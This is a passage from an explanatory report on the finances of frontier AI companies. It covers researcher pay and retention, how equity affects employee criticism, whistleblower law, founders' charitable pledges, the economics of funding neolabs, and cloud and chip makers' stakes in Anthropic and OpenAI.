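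Altman told OpenAI's researchers that Meta had recruited a few great people but had failed to get its first choices. He also wrote that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". OpenAI also paid its own employees well. The Wall Street Journal put their average stock pay at about $1.5 million each in 2025, based on figures that OpenAI had given investors. This average includes staff outside research and can hide large differences between people.

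Anthropic refused to match individual offers. It assigns each new employee to a level that determines pay, and it does not negotiate the level. Amodei argued that someone should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, happened to pick them. He said that some of his staff would not even talk to Zuckerberg, and that Meta was trying to buy "something that can't be bought", meaning agreement with a company's mission. But TechRepublic names two Anthropic engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who reportedly left for Meta.

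In hindsight, even employees who did not care about the mission could have had good reason to turn Meta down. A researcher who held Anthropic shares worth about $20 million at the March 2025 price would have had nearly $300 million at the listing price, as much as the highest reported offer from Meta. Nobody could be sure of this in 2025, and few employees probably held that much, but anyone who expected Anthropic to grow quickly had a financial reason to stay.

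Anthropic's stock pay has since become very large, even though the company refused to join a bidding war and does not negotiate pay individually. At the end of June 2026, it still had $23.7 billion of RSU costs to record over an average of about 2.1 years, according to IBTimes UK. That is about $4.5 million for each of its 5,300 employees, though the figure cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's one-year average.

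### Which companies keep their researchers?

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers using a database of more than 650 million professionals. TechRepublic describes its measure as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later. Anthropic kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much, especially as Anthropic was new and had hired relatively few people. The figures predate Meta's recruitment campaign, so they don't measure how well Anthropic retained staff during it.

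SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). SignalFire expected some of this difference, because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

SignalFire used a different measure that August and reached a more favourable result for Meta. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports that two engineers had joined Meta over the previous year for each one who left. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had too short a history to assess their retention well.

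Zeki, another company that tracks technical staff, has more recent data. Its 2025 ratios of arrivals to departures were 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta, according to Fortune (2026). DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026.

These ratios reflect growth more than loyalty. Two companies that each start the year with 1,000 employees and lose 100 of them would have ratios of 18 to 1 and 2 to 1 if the first hired 1,800 people and the second hired 200. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, so its ratio would have been high even with ordinary losses. DeepMind's decline could come from slower hiring, more departures or both. Anthropic clearly attracts researchers, but neither dataset can separate the effects of its mission, the quality of its models and the rise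 in its share price.

### Does equity keep staff quiet?

Equity could discourage employees from criticizing their company because criticism might lower the share price, or because the company might dismiss them and they would lose any unvested shares. For most employees, dismissal is a much greater risk. In the example above, a 1% fall in the share price would cost the researcher about $148,000, while dismissal on the day of the listing would cost $8.6 million. One person's criticism is also unlikely to affect the price for long.

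The clearest evidence that a company used equity to discourage criticism comes from OpenAI. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Under ordinary vesting, departing employees lose only the equity they have not yet earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company dropped the clause and released former employees from the promise.

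Under OpenAI's agreements, criticizing the company could cost people money. It is unclear from the agreements how many people kept quiet for this reason, since some had nothing critical to say and others might have stayed silent anyway.

The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 is weaker evidence that pay affects what employees say. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. They had a strong financial reason to want him back, because the crisis put at risk a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. But threatening to leave was also a financial risk, since a mass departure could have destroyed the value of those shares, although Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many employees also trusted Altman, and the board had barely explained its decision, so it is hard to know how much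 the money mattered.

Other employees have criticised their companies despite holding equity. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled “A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence”. They said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also asked companies not to punish critics by withholding vested equity. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

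A much larger letter, “Pacing the Frontier”, appeared in July 2026. It launched with 1,134 signatories, all of them at companies building advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later it had more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary.

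Signing this letter carried little risk, since Amodei signed it himself and OpenAI issued a statement of support, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories were also asking for the ability to slow down later, not for their employers to give up revenue now. Still, a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, so the letter is some evidence that owning equity does not stop employees from supporting limits on their industry. It provides little evidence about whether they would oppose their own managers.

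A letter against military uses of AI, also from 2026, is a better test of that. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked for limits while their companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement with the US government that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They were arguing against business their own companies might win. Signing in large numbers also made it harder for managers to single anyone out.

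Resigning can cost researchers equity. Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic over three years, announced his departure from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the two companies were “racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives” (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He argued that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

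His resignation shows that equity doesn't always keep people quiet. It also makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, since he gave up shares in the company he was supposedly promoting. But nobody has reported how large the grant was, and he still owns equity in OpenAI, so he may have been wealthy enough to give up the shares. His willingness to lose money also doesn't prove that his predictions are right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, and that he feared it might do so under competitive pressure.

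Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Their cases may be better evidence than his of whether pay keeps researchers silent, because they still had jobs and probably unvested shares to lose. The criticism did not prevent a successful listing. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, but ten weeks later Anthropic sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had originally proposed.

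Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. They may have waited for the money, or they may have become worried only late in their careers. The timing of a single departure rarely shows which. When Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safety at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a vague letter about a world in peril, PC Gamer joked that his shares might just have vested, but offered no evidence that they had.

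A proper test of whether pay affects what employees say would compare how often they criticise their companies just before and just after large vesting dates, or compare colleagues with similar views but very different amounts of equity. Companies have the necessary records but have not published them. Well-known critics show that some people will accept the financial cost of speaking out, but without such a comparison we don't know how many others decided against it.

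Money could also affect what researchers believe, so they may sincerely repeat a convenient belief rather than hide their doubts. Someone who gains from their company's rapid growth may find it easier to accept that a rival would be more dangerous. Coxon described “excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China” that helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead. This is one former employee's impression, and people there would fear competitors even if they held no shares.

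### Legal protection for whistleblowers

The United States has no federal law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

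The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation for reporting violations of federal law, weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. The bill offers no financial reward. A general warning like Coxon's, that the whole industry is moving too fast, might not qualify, because he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a law or ignoring a specific danger.

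Existing laws reward whistleblowers in some cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission can reward people who report securities fraud, which could include lying to investors about AI. The False Claims Act lets individuals sue on the government's behalf when it has been defrauded, and they may receive part of any money recovered. Neither helps an employee who believes that a lawful product is dangerous.

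California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by barring developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to a manager. It protects only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents. A researcher who discovers a problem while working on something else may have to rely on general employment law.

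Such laws address researchers' fear of being dismissed and losing their unvested shares, but they cannot do much about researchers' wish to see the share price rise.

### Do charitable pledges change the incentive?

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledges were worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL, which implies that each founder would, on average, give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. The S-1 describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable.

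Many employees also plan to give, and Anthropic matches their gifts with non-voting shares. It adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff, and one for each donated by people whose job offers came on or after 17 May 2024. So a longer-serving employee can keep a share worth $83 or direct $332 to charity. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays a TechCrunch estimate that staff may have pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add about $53 billion. Anthropic has already recorded a $2 billion cost for matching shares that employees donated in August 2026.

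Besides the match, employees who pledge shares receive special voting shares almost in proportion to what they have pledged, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These shares carry votes on certain matters but no claim on profits.

A founder who cares only about personal wealth has less reason to want the shares to rise after making a sincere pledge, because 80 cents of each extra dollar will go to someone else. The effect may be small in practice, because economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to a person as their wealth grows, and someone with $4 billion can already buy almost anything they want.

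The pledge could instead give a founder who wants to do good more reason to seek growth than a selfish billionaire has. If the share price doubles, the charitable gift grows from $16 billion to $32 billion, and the second $16 billion could buy almost as many vaccines or bed nets as the first. Extra money spent on personal goods such as houses becomes less valuable to the founder more quickly. The incentive to give more still has limits, since charities may struggle to spend such sums well.

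Matching ties employees' charitable giving more closely to the share price. For each share a longer-serving employee donates, a one-dollar rise in the share price adds four dollars to the gift, three of them from the company. Since employees can donate only vested shares, those who want to give also have a reason to stay. Anthropic's own charitable fund, which holds about 5% of the company, has a similar link to the share price. The board can choose to add up to 2% more each time the price rises by 50%.

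A donor might still prefer slower growth, since someone who believes that faster AI development raises the risk of catastrophe should weigh that harm against the good their donations do. Critics doubt that donors will judge this fairly. Transformer quotes a prediction that donors from within the industry will be “hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them” and will favour charities whose aims suit their companies. Most of these gifts have not been made yet, so the prediction is largely untested. But donors are as prone as anyone to believe what suits them, and it is more comfortable to want growth in order to save lives than to get rich.

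The pledges also rise in value with Anthropic's shares, whether or not anyone gives anything. In February 2026, Transformer calculated that the founders' pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion at Anthropic's valuation at the time. By November they were worth almost three times as much. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom KSL interviewed, says that few technology executives have managed to give nearly everything away.

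Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic, went further than a pledge by moving their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Their spokesperson said they did this to avoid profiting personally, but the nonprofit will still have more to spend if Anthropic grows. To stop their giving from depending on Anthropic's growth, donors would have to sell their shares and invest the money elsewhere, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell most of theirs until at least spring 2027.

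## Why do investors fund research laboratories that have no product?

Some well-known researchers leave the AGI companies and start their own laboratories, which the industry calls neolabs. Since 2024 neolabs have raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, often before having anything to sell. Investors expect most neolabs to fail, but they fund them because one that reached AGI, or found a far cheaper way to train models, could return hundreds of times their investment. If the research fails, a larger company may still pay for the team.

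### Nine neolabs and their research

Most figures in the table come from *The Virgin Unicorns*, by the computer scientist Etzioni, and *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a comparison of six laboratories by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Figures for the latest rounds come from *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026), *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* (UA.News) and *Neolabs* (Ámbito).

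| Laboratory | Founders and where they came from | Raised | Valuation | Research bet | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever and others, OpenAI | about $8 billion | $32 billion (2025) | A new learning principle that makes AI more robust | None |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati and others, OpenAI | over $2 billion | $12 billion | Models that people can adapt to their own purposes | Tinker, Inkling |
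| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, DeepMind | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | Learning by trial and error instead of from human data | None |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun and others, Meta | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion | World models, which predict how surroundings change | None |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, DeepMind | about $4.6 billion | $25 billion before its last round | Models that anyone can download | Beam 1.0 |
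| Humans& | Researchers from Anthropic, xAI and Google | $480 million | $4.48 billion | AI that helps people work together | None |
| Flapping Airplanes | Ben and Asher Spector, Stanford; Aidan Smith | $1.18 billion | $6 billion (reported) | Training with far less data | None |
| Mirendil | Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, Anthropic | $200 million | – | Autonomous AI systems for research | None |
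| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean and three colleagues, Google | $1.2 billion | about $10 billion (reported talks) | AI that runs experiments and learns from them | Early results shared with a few companies |

The figures for SSI and Reflection are less certain than most. In July, the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced a "substantial investment" in SSI without giving the amount. Reuters put it at $5 billion, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia*. CTech also says that SSI had raised around $7 billion before that, but FutureSearch and Mint both give about $3 billion. The $32 billion valuation predates the July investment and was reported in April 2025 by Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. For Reflection, FutureSearch describes a March 2026 round that got little press coverage, while Etzioni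 still lists an $8 billion valuation.

Etzioni says all twelve laboratories in his table argue, in some form, that making language models larger will not produce AGI. Silver calls human data a fossil fuel. His laboratory uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Discovery Loop, founded after Etzioni made his table, is closer to the large companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to automate research. Its agents propose an experiment, run it, study the result and try again.

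Investors often know little about the research they are funding. When Sutskever described SSI's plans on a podcast in November 2025, he said only that he had some promising ideas to investigate. He has told the public nothing about how the research works, though Nvidia says it saw some of the research before investing.

### Founders from companies and universities

More than 40 neolab founders have come from DeepMind, more than from the other three leading laboratories combined, according to Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in neolabs. Investors sometimes approach researchers years before they leave to found a company. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Heather Gorham, then a partner at the venture firm Flying Fish, approached Silver in early 2024 in case he ever left DeepMind. He left about two years later. Flying Fish made the first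 investment in his company, and Gorham has since joined the company with the title of cofounder.

The most famous founders can choose between investors. Dean wrote in Radical Ventures' *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop* that he and his colleagues showed their plans to a handful of venture firms and then chose two, including Radical, to lead the round. The company had 43 staff in December, so it had raised about $28 million per employee.

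Students are founding laboratories too. Ben Spector was 25 when he took leave from his PhD at Stanford in September 2025 to start Flapping Airplanes. He had no product idea or conventional pitch for investors. His brother Asher had recently finished a statistics PhD at Stanford, and Smith, the third founder, was 21. By January they had eleven employees, including an 18-year-old still in high school. They recruited people who would otherwise have started a PhD or joined a trading firm, because a start-up can rarely outbid Meta or OpenAI for famous researchers. David Cahn of Sequoia, one of their investors, told Mint that he was very interested in 22-year-olds who would spend the next ten years trying to find AGI.

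Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer science professor, told Mint that he had not seen so much turnover in academia in a decade of teaching, and worried about who would train the next generation. He had just raised $50 million for his own neolab, Inception, because he thought it was "now or never". If researchers expect this funding to end soon, students have a good reason to leave now and finish their degrees later, if at all.

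### How many neolabs are there?

Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs, which raised $40 billion over three years. The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, with $23 billion between them, according to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

The extra year probably explains little of the difference. Radical also says that in the last year alone, neolabs raised about seven times the $5.3 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised before ChatGPT. That is about $37 billion, which leaves only about $3 billion for the earlier years.

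The definitions matter more. Radical includes start-ups seeking long-term technical breakthroughs in many fields, and says only $15 billion went to those pursuing general intelligence. The Economist seems to have left out at least one very large company, Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded. Project Prometheus had raised $16.2 billion by the time of Etzioni's table. That sum and the $8 billion The Economist gives for SSI would together exceed The Economist's total for all 29 laboratories.

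Both totals are small beside the nearly $400 billion that Radical gives for OpenAI, Anthropic and the other leading laboratories.

### How one success can pay for many failures

A venture fund cannot lose more on a company than it invested. A fund that puts equal sums into 20 companies still triples its money if 19 become worthless and the last returns 60 times what the fund put into it. Fund managers therefore care more about how large a success could be than about how often they fail.

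Investors in these laboratories have OpenAI's example in mind. Etzioni says it had no consumer product for seven years, then went from no revenue to more than $10 billion in the three years after ChatGPT appeared. Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in OpenAI or Anthropic and made large gains on paper, have also backed several neolabs.

Investing in a laboratory that has no product can work as insurance for a fund that owns shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Those shares should gain value if larger language models keep improving, but if progress stalls, a laboratory with a different method might take over. The investment can therefore make sense even if the fund thinks the new method will probably fail. *Better Wings*, in which Google's venture arm GV explains its investment in Flapping Airplanes, emphasizes that backers of the established laboratories had also invested.

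The sums show how small the chance of success can be. Suppose a fund bought shares in Ineffable at its $5.1 billion valuation, and the company later reached $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth at its listing. If share sales to pay for compute diluted the fund's stake by 60% along the way, each dollar invested would return

(1,500 / 5.1) × (1 − 0.6) ≈ 118 dollars.

The fund would break even, on average, if the chance of this outcome were 1 in 118, or just under 0.9%. Most funds want much more than their money back. A return of 30% a year for five years would multiply an investment by about 3.7 (1.3⁵), so the chance would have to be 3.7 in 118, or about 3%.

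Dilution of 60% is not extreme, because Anthropic's new shares cut earlier shareholders' percentage stakes by about 39% in the 20 months before its listing. The size and date of the success are much harder to guess. The table shows how much they matter when the entry price and dilution stay the same.

| Final value of the company | Return per dollar | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed for 30% a year over five years | Over ten years |
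|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $8 | 13% | 47% | impossible |
| $500 billion | $39 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 35% |
| $1.5 trillion | $118 | 0.9% | 3.2% | 12% |

Even if success meant a company worth $100 billion, a fund with this target would need almost an even chance of that success within five years. In *The Neolab Wild West*, written for the venture firm NEA, Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) expect the first commercial signal to take five to seven years, so the ten-year column may be more realistic.

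The calculation leaves out the fund's fees and the difficulty of selling a large holding at the quoted price. It also treats each laboratory separately. If 40 laboratories each had a 3.2% chance of reaching $1.5 trillion, we would expect one or two of them to do so. The market would need room for at least one more company the size of Anthropic, and the first laboratory to succeed might take that market from the others.

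Etzioni makes a similar calculation for his twelve laboratories together. They were worth about $127 billion in total, and early-stage investors aim for ten times their money, so a single winner would have to reach about $1.3 trillion if the others returned nothing. He does not allow for dilution, and with the 60% dilution used above, the winner would need to be worth about $3.2 trillion.

The calculation shows that buying the shares could be rational. But nobody can measure whether a new research method has a 1% or a 3% chance of producing AGI, so an investor can justify almost any price by assuming a slightly better chance or a larger payoff.

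### What investors get if the research fails

The worked example assumed that investors get nothing if the start-up fails. In practice, a larger company may want the researchers even if their idea has failed. Radical Ventures calls this its base case, the outcome to expect if things go neither very well nor very badly. The larger company may buy the whole start-up, or it may only hire the leaders and license the technology, which is called a reverse acquihire. The table shows the best-known deals, including Meta's purchase of a large minority stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data and already had substantial revenue. Most of the figures come from press reports at the time because the companies published few terms.

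| Start-up | Larger company | Payment | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | about $650 million | Investors, who got back slightly more than they had put in |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | about $330 million | Investors, who roughly recovered their money |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Investors, founders and staff with shares, at about 2.5 times the last valuation |
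| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Shareholders, including staff with vested shares, who also kept a stake |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | About half to investors and half in pay for some 40 people whom Google hired |

Ordinary employees did worst at Windsurf, a maker of programming tools. Google hired its chief executive and part of its research team, and most of the other 250 or so staff at first stood to gain little. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company and promised every employee a share of the proceeds.

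These deals reduce investors' losses when a laboratory fails, but they do less to justify the prices investors pay. If an unsuccessful Ineffable had an even chance of returning its investors' money after five years, they would need about a 0.4% chance of a $1.5 trillion success to break even, instead of 0.9%. But a fund that wants 30% a year would still need a 2.7% chance, down from 3.2%, because getting its money back after five years is far below its target.

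A larger company can avoid paying a start-up's investors by hiring its researchers one at a time, because an ordinary job offer gives the investors nothing. Thinking Machines lost one founder, Andrew Tulloch, to Meta in October 2025 and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI in January 2026. Mint reports that these departures rattled investors, who now ask founders more about their motives. A partner at the venture capital firm GV wants to know whether founders will stay for ten years or have "four houses that they need to pay" for.

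Large first rounds are partly an attempt to secure researchers. According to Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות*, many funds see $100 or $200 million as a way to secure a team of about 15 leading researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta can bid for them. Some investors now view elite researchers as an asset class, according to Radical Ventures, but the researchers can still resign after a fund invests.

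Competition authorities have looked at several reverse acquihires, partly because companies might use them to avoid merger review. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, although Microsoft had not bought the company, but cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The European Commission dropped its own review that month, after a court ruling limited its power over small deals and member states withdrew their requests for a review. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly asked about the Inflection and Adept deals, and the Justice Department reportedly asked about the Character.AI deal. None of these inquiries is known to have undone a deal. But Radical warns that scrutiny is increasing and that most natural buyers already have a partner, so investors who buy neolab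 shares today may find fewer companies willing to pay for a failed team.

### Noam Shazeer's career

Noam Shazeer has been through most of these arrangements. He joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. He and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, built a chatbot that Google was reluctant to release, and in 2021 they left to found Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

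In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire back Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their researchers. Shazeer's share was reportedly hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than he could have earned in salary had he stayed. Google made him a technical lead of Gemini, its main family of models, alongside Dean and Oriol Vinyals. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, and two months later Dean and Vinyals left to found Discovery Loop.

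Google therefore had Shazeer back for less than two years. It may still consider the money well spent, since it also got a licence and other researchers, and Gemini improved a great deal in that time. His career shows that researchers can earn a lot by leaving to found a company, even if the company doesn't become a giant. But his case is unusual, because few people have helped invent something the whole industry depends on.

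### Are investors paying for fame?

Etzioni argues that neolab investors are "pricing CVs, not products". He compares the laboratories to biotechnology companies, which also spend years on research that usually fails. He cites a study of 319 biotechnology companies that went public between 1997 and 2016, which found that they created over $100 billion of net value for shareholders, although more than half failed. But biotechnology investors usually release money in stages as a drug passes its trials. Neolabs often get a billion dollars at once, so their investors have less chance to stop paying if early results are poor.

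A startup's valuation can also rise on very little evidence. Newcomer's *Startups Work to Impress on X as VCs Look for Buzz* reports that TypeSafe AI, a company with no revenue, received offers valuing it at $7.5 billion after a video about its model went viral, 40 times its value less than a month earlier. However, the founder had worked at OpenAI and Google, and investors had a model to look at.

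Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital expects the vast majority of neolabs to produce something only slightly better than what exists, which he thinks won't be enough. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) notes that Google, Microsoft and Meta have more compute and data and can bear losses for longer. Reflection, for instance, rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month, according to FutureSearch. In about two and a half years, the rent alone would use up all the money Reflection has raised.

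The previous wave of AI start-ups gives some support to the critics. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) revisited the 14 leading generative AI companies of early 2024. Two years later, the valuations of nine had stalled, and three of the ten best funded had gone bankrupt, lost their teams to larger companies or become shells. But the list also included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose gains far exceeded the others' combined losses. An investor who had bought stakes in all 14 would have done very well, though partly because those two were already ahead at the start.

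FutureSearch doubts that neolabs can catch up in time. Its median forecast for when each lab will first have a model among the world's best is April 2031 for SSI, October 2031 for Reflection and January 2032 for Thinking Machines. The medians for Ineffable, Discovery Loop and AMI Labs range from 2036 to 2039. The forecasts are very uncertain, and SSI's range starts in November 2027. FutureSearch concludes that the investors must expect language models to stop improving, because otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic would reach superintelligence first. But FutureSearch helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, and someone who expects slower progress would have more reason to think neolabs have time. Investors may also hope to sell their shares before anyone reaches AGI.

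Joshi and colleagues reply on the investors' behalf, but defend only some neolabs. They think the best returns will come from laboratories that specialise in a field such as chemistry, collect data that nobody else has and check results by experiment. They point to Prior Labs, which builds models for data in tables. The software company SAP acquired it in May 2026 with a commitment of more than €1 billion. They put SSI and Humans& in the same crowded category as OpenAI and Anthropic, so their argument gives little support for funding laboratories that want to build AGI. Like Radical, NEA owns shares in neolabs and invites founders to get in touch.

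For now, investors' gains are mostly on paper. Flapping Airplanes' reported valuation quadrupled between January and October 2026, although the company had no product on sale. The first investors can claim a large profit, but that profit depends on what later investors were willing to pay, and some of the first investors also invested later.

### What neolabs have released or sold so far

Fewer than 35% of The Economist's 29 laboratories had released anything commercial by October 2026, although slightly more than half had published code. Thinking Machines has gone furthest among the AGI laboratories in the first table. It offers Tinker, a tool for adapting models, and has released a large model called Inkling. Inkling entered the Artificial Analysis index, which combines scores from several tests, in thirteenth place out of about a hundred. Thinking Machines was seeking money at a valuation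 of around $50 billion when founders left in January. It has lost three founders but has not broken up, and FutureSearch still lists only a little over $2 billion raised.

Reflection released its first model, Beam 1.0, on 16 October. It scored 30 on the same index, where fifth place then required 54. World Labs, which the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li co-founded, offers some partners Marble, a tool that generates three-dimensional scenes.

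Discovery Loop is only four months old. It has run more than 5,000 automated rounds of improvement on its own models and equipment, by its own count, and has begun to share results with a small group of companies, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026). In more than two years, SSI has released no product and published no research, consistent with its plan to release nothing before superintelligence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it is close to a breakthrough or has made no progress.

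## Why do technology giants, chip makers and states finance AGI companies?

Cloud and chip companies finance AGI companies because AGI companies are among their largest customers, and because shares in them have risen enormously in value. The investors also get models to resell, and some protection if a rival's AI turns out better than their own. Part of the money they invest comes back to them as payment for chips and cloud services, which makes the real demand for AI harder to judge. States have other reasons, such as wanting a leading laboratory at home.

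### What suppliers get for their money

Amazon's deal with Anthropic is mostly about selling compute. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, by April 2036, and must pay the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Explained*. Lawyers call this a take-or-pay contract. In return, Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and agreed to provide up to $15 billion of further financing, in instalments as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. Anthropic has a similar contract with Google, for at least $111.1 billion by July 2033, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

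The cloud companies also want models to offer their customers. A business that already keeps its data on AWS can buy Claude there, and might move elsewhere if it couldn't. Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft also uses Claude in its assistant, Copilot. When Microsoft and Nvidia announced they would invest in Anthropic, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the companies would increasingly be each other's customers, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*.

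Amazon has gained more on its Anthropic shares than it could have planned for. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares after the listing, plus notes that it can gradually convert into about 1.55 billion more. At the listing price of $83, the shares and notes together were worth about $289 billion, or 22 times what Amazon had invested. That is more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend at AWS, at minimum, over ten years, and Amazon still has to pay for buildings, chips and power out of those sales. But Amazon's gain on the shares and notes is so far only on paper. Google's 13.4% stake was worth about $147 billion at that price.

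Google's stake in Anthropic also offsets some of the risk that Claude takes customers from its Gemini models. Google would lose those sales but gain from its Anthropic shares and from Anthropic's cloud bills. Microsoft built much of its AI business around OpenAI and now also earns money from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) describes this as a stronger position whichever company pulls ahead. Chip makers spread their investments in the same way. The board of TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*.

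This insurance offers investors financial returns more than control. Amazon's shares carry no votes and it has no seat on Anthropic's board, so if Anthropic built AGI, Amazon would share in the profits but would not decide how the technology was used. Anthropic told investors that the three cloud companies are at once its shareholders, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

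### The argument that spending too little is riskier

Executives often defend their AI spending by arguing that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. In July 2024 Google's Sundar Pichai told analysts that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly.

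The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right. A company that sees a 10% chance of losing $1.5 trillion in value by falling behind could sensibly risk $150 billion to remove that chance. But as with the neolabs, nobody can measure that probability. The spending also protects a company less when every rival matches it, because none of them gains a lead. And a company that has built too much can't just wait for demand to arrive, because servers last only about six years.

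Shareholders have reacted to AI spending in mixed ways. By 25 November 2026, Alphabet's shares had fallen about 35% from their mid-year level, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Todd Schoenberger, an investment manager, complained that the companies seemed to be trying to outspend one another and had to show that the money was worth it. Yet a week earlier, investors had ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on sale, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Investors may be happy to pay for AI at a company whose AI revenue is growing very quickly, but less happy to see Google spend its advertising profits on it.

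### Following one dollar

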